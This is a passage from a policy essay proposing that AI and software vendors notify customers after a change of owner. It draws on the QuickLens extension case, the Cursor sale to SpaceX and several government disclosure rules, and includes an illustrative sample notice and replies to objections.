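The update came 16 days after the transfer, when the new owner controlled the account that published updates, which suggests the new owner was responsible. Someone else could have broken into that account, but an unrelated break-in is less likely because ShotBird, another extension by the same developer, also turned malicious after a transfer that winter.

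Google's rules for the store require users' explicit consent before a developer hands over their data in a merger or a sale of assets. However, the buyer of QuickLens did not need old data, because the update could collect new data from users' browsers. The update also requested new permissions. Chrome asks users to approve some kinds of permission before an extension can continue, but the request does not mention a new owner.

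The new owner's email address was on the store's public listing from the start of February. Users had no reason to check it because the extension still worked. A message from Google on the day of the transfer would have given them 16 days to remove the extension. Google could also have suspended the badge and manually reviewed the new owner's first update.

### Choices in designing a notice

The existing rules differ in what triggers a report and what happens if a company fails to make one.

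| | GSA's final clause | Pentagon's proposal | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Weaker guardrails, more bias or worse answers | A change in foreign interests or beneficial owners | Transfer of a frontier model, or a material change in the reported information |
| Recipient | The contracting agency | A defense security agency | A state office |
| Deadline | Seven calendar days | Reports must stay current | No set number of days |
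| Verification | The government's own automated tests | The agency decides whether a contractor is eligible | No routine check in the disclosure section |
| Consequence | Suspension of the model or termination of the contract, with liability for shutdown costs of up to 25% of the order | No award, modification or option above $5 million without eligible status | $1,000 a day |

A notice to customers could be due when the companies sign the deal, when it closes, or when the new owner first makes a material change. At Cursor, a notice at signing would have reached customers in June, before the product offered Grok 4.5. A notice at closing would have come four months after the joint work began. A notice at the first material change would have led to an argument over whether that change was the arrival of Grok, an edit to the data-use page, or OpenAI's decision to leave.

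A better rule would require a first notice when the deal becomes public or closes, whichever comes first, and further notices of material changes for two years. That period would have been just long enough to cover WhatsApp's change of privacy policy.

The vendor should send the notice to customers' administrators and to people who use the product outside an organisation. It should also publish the notice on a permanent web page, so that researchers can compare it with later versions. When a small extension changes owner, the app store should notify its users, because the developer may have no way to contact them.

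Notice rules could also cover companies that supply AI models to the vendor. During the GSA consultation, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause applies its requirements to subcontractors that handle government data. A similar rule for customer notices would require a supplier that receives customers' prompts to tell the vendor when the supplier has a new owner, and the vendor would then have to tell its customers. The developer of an open-weight model that the vendor runs itself would not have to give notice.

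The notice should cover model choice, safety configuration, data handling and monitoring. Under model choice, it should name the base model behind any model the vendor presents as its own. For example, Cursor's Composer was a further-trained version of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, according to daily.dev. A bank with a policy on Chinese models would want to know this regardless of who owned Cursor.

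Notice deadlines should depend on when the vendor learns of an event. A vendor can announce a planned change 30 days ahead, but can report a fault only after finding it. The GSA draft made this distinction and also required immediate notice of emergencies.

Customers can verify some of the claims in a notice themselves. The June draft let the government test models without revealing its questions, so that contractors could not prepare for them. A customer can do the same with a private set of prompts. For facts that outside tests cannot verify, such as who can read stored files, a named officer should sign the statement, and an auditor should be able to examine the access logs.

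The most practical penalty for a missed notice is to let customers cancel their contracts and get a refund of prepaid fees, since they can do this without waiting for a regulator to act.

### A sample notice for Cursor

The notice below is an illustration, and neither Cursor nor SpaceX issued it. It is dated Monday, August 31, 2026, the first working day after OpenAI announced its decision. The shutoff date comes from OpenAI, and the information about the training agreement comes from ABI Research's *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for US$60 Billion*. Fields are blank where public information does not settle the answer.

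| Notice of a new owner (illustration) | August 31, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Vendor and product | Anysphere, Inc., maker of Cursor |
| New owner | SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models |
| Dates of the deal | Agreement in June 2026, closing on August 14 |
| Joint work before the closing | Since April, including an agreement to train Composer 2.5 on SpaceX's computers |
| *Model choice:* suppliers | OpenAI proposes to end access on November 12 and will supply no new models before then |
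| *Model choice:* changes to Auto's routing rules | |
| *Safety configuration:* changes to hidden instructions | |
| *Safety configuration:* changes to filters or refusal rules | |
| *Data handling:* model providers | SpaceXAI joined the list on the data-use page in July |
| *Data handling:* what happens to stored embeddings and file names | |
| *Data handling:* SpaceX's access to customers' code | |
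| *Data handling:* whether the promise not to train binds SpaceX | |
| *Monitoring:* latest outside assessment | AIUC-1 certificate, announced on August 13, before the closing |
| *Monitoring:* date of the next assessment | |
| What customers can do | Use their own OpenAI key for local Chat and Agent features, but not for Tab, Auto or cloud agents |
| Next update and responsible officer | |

A patient customer could have filled in the completed lines from news reports and web pages. Only the companies can fill in the empty lines, which is the reason to require a notice. Several need only a yes or no. For example, Cursor could say whether it had changed its hidden instructions since the sale closed, without publishing the instructions themselves.

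The vendor should also be required to keep the notice up to date, because the line on OpenAI would have needed correcting in November and again in December.

### Objections and replies

Companies have good reasons to keep negotiations secret, and requiring vendors to announce them could also hurt customers. Anthropic withdrew models from Windsurf over a reported sale to OpenAI that never closed. If vendors had to announce every serious offer, more suppliers might react this way to deals that later collapsed. These are good reasons not to require notice during talks, but they are weak once the sale has closed and the new owner can direct the vendor. A notice at that point would not need to include the price.

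A notice can be useful even though few people will read it. Most users of QuickLens would probably have ignored an email about its new owner, especially if they received several such emails a month. But John Tuckner of Annex Security traced the history of QuickLens from its sale listing and its page in the store. At a large company, one administrator who reads a notice can change the settings for thousands of employees. To send fewer messages, vendors could email people only about the sale and changes that affect them, and leave the rest on the web page.

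When a sale changes nothing in the product, the vendor could write "no changes planned", which would take a minute and give customers a dated statement to hold it to. But every vendor might write this by default, including those whose new owners have not decided yet. It would be more useful to promise no material change for 90 days without telling customers first, except for urgent security fixes.

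Small vendors have a stronger complaint, because a company with five employees cannot test every update that OpenAI or Google makes. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) raised the concern that small firms would struggle to report changes when the AI platforms they build on are updated often. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, also objected to the burden on small companies.

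The June draft would have required contractors to certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether the model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says many contractors cannot find this out because suppliers typically do not tell them. The group asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when a supplier refuses to cooperate.

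That request is reasonable, and a notice to customers could work the same way. The vendor would report on what it controls, pass on what its supplier tells it, and say where the supplier did not answer, since customers would learn something from that too.

Exempting small vendors altogether would be a mistake. The Pentagon's $5 million threshold may suit defense contracts, but a similar threshold for software sales would probably have excluded the sale of QuickLens, which did more direct harm to users than many larger deals. A short form and help from the app store would reduce the burden on small vendors while still informing their users.

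The most serious objection is that a change of owner is the wrong trigger for notice. Anthropic made Claude Code worse in 2026 without being sold, and a customer whose feature starts refusing ordinary requests has the same problem whoever owns the vendor. On this view, vendors should report every material change, and customers need not care about sales. GSA's seven-day rule already works this way.

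If lawmakers adopt only one duty, it should be the duty to report material changes, because it would cover more of the harm. For instance, it would have applied to OpenAI's planned departure from Cursor, and it would apply to a new owner that removed a filter. It would also avoid disputes about whether a licence-and-hire deal or a minority stake counts as a change of control.

But a sale can alter a customer's risk even if the product hasn't changed, for example if the new parent gains access to stored prompts. Notice of the sale lets the customer ask about this, delete old files and save the feature's answers to a set of test questions before the feature changes. Since the vendor already knows who bought it, adding this notice to a general duty to report changes would take little extra work.
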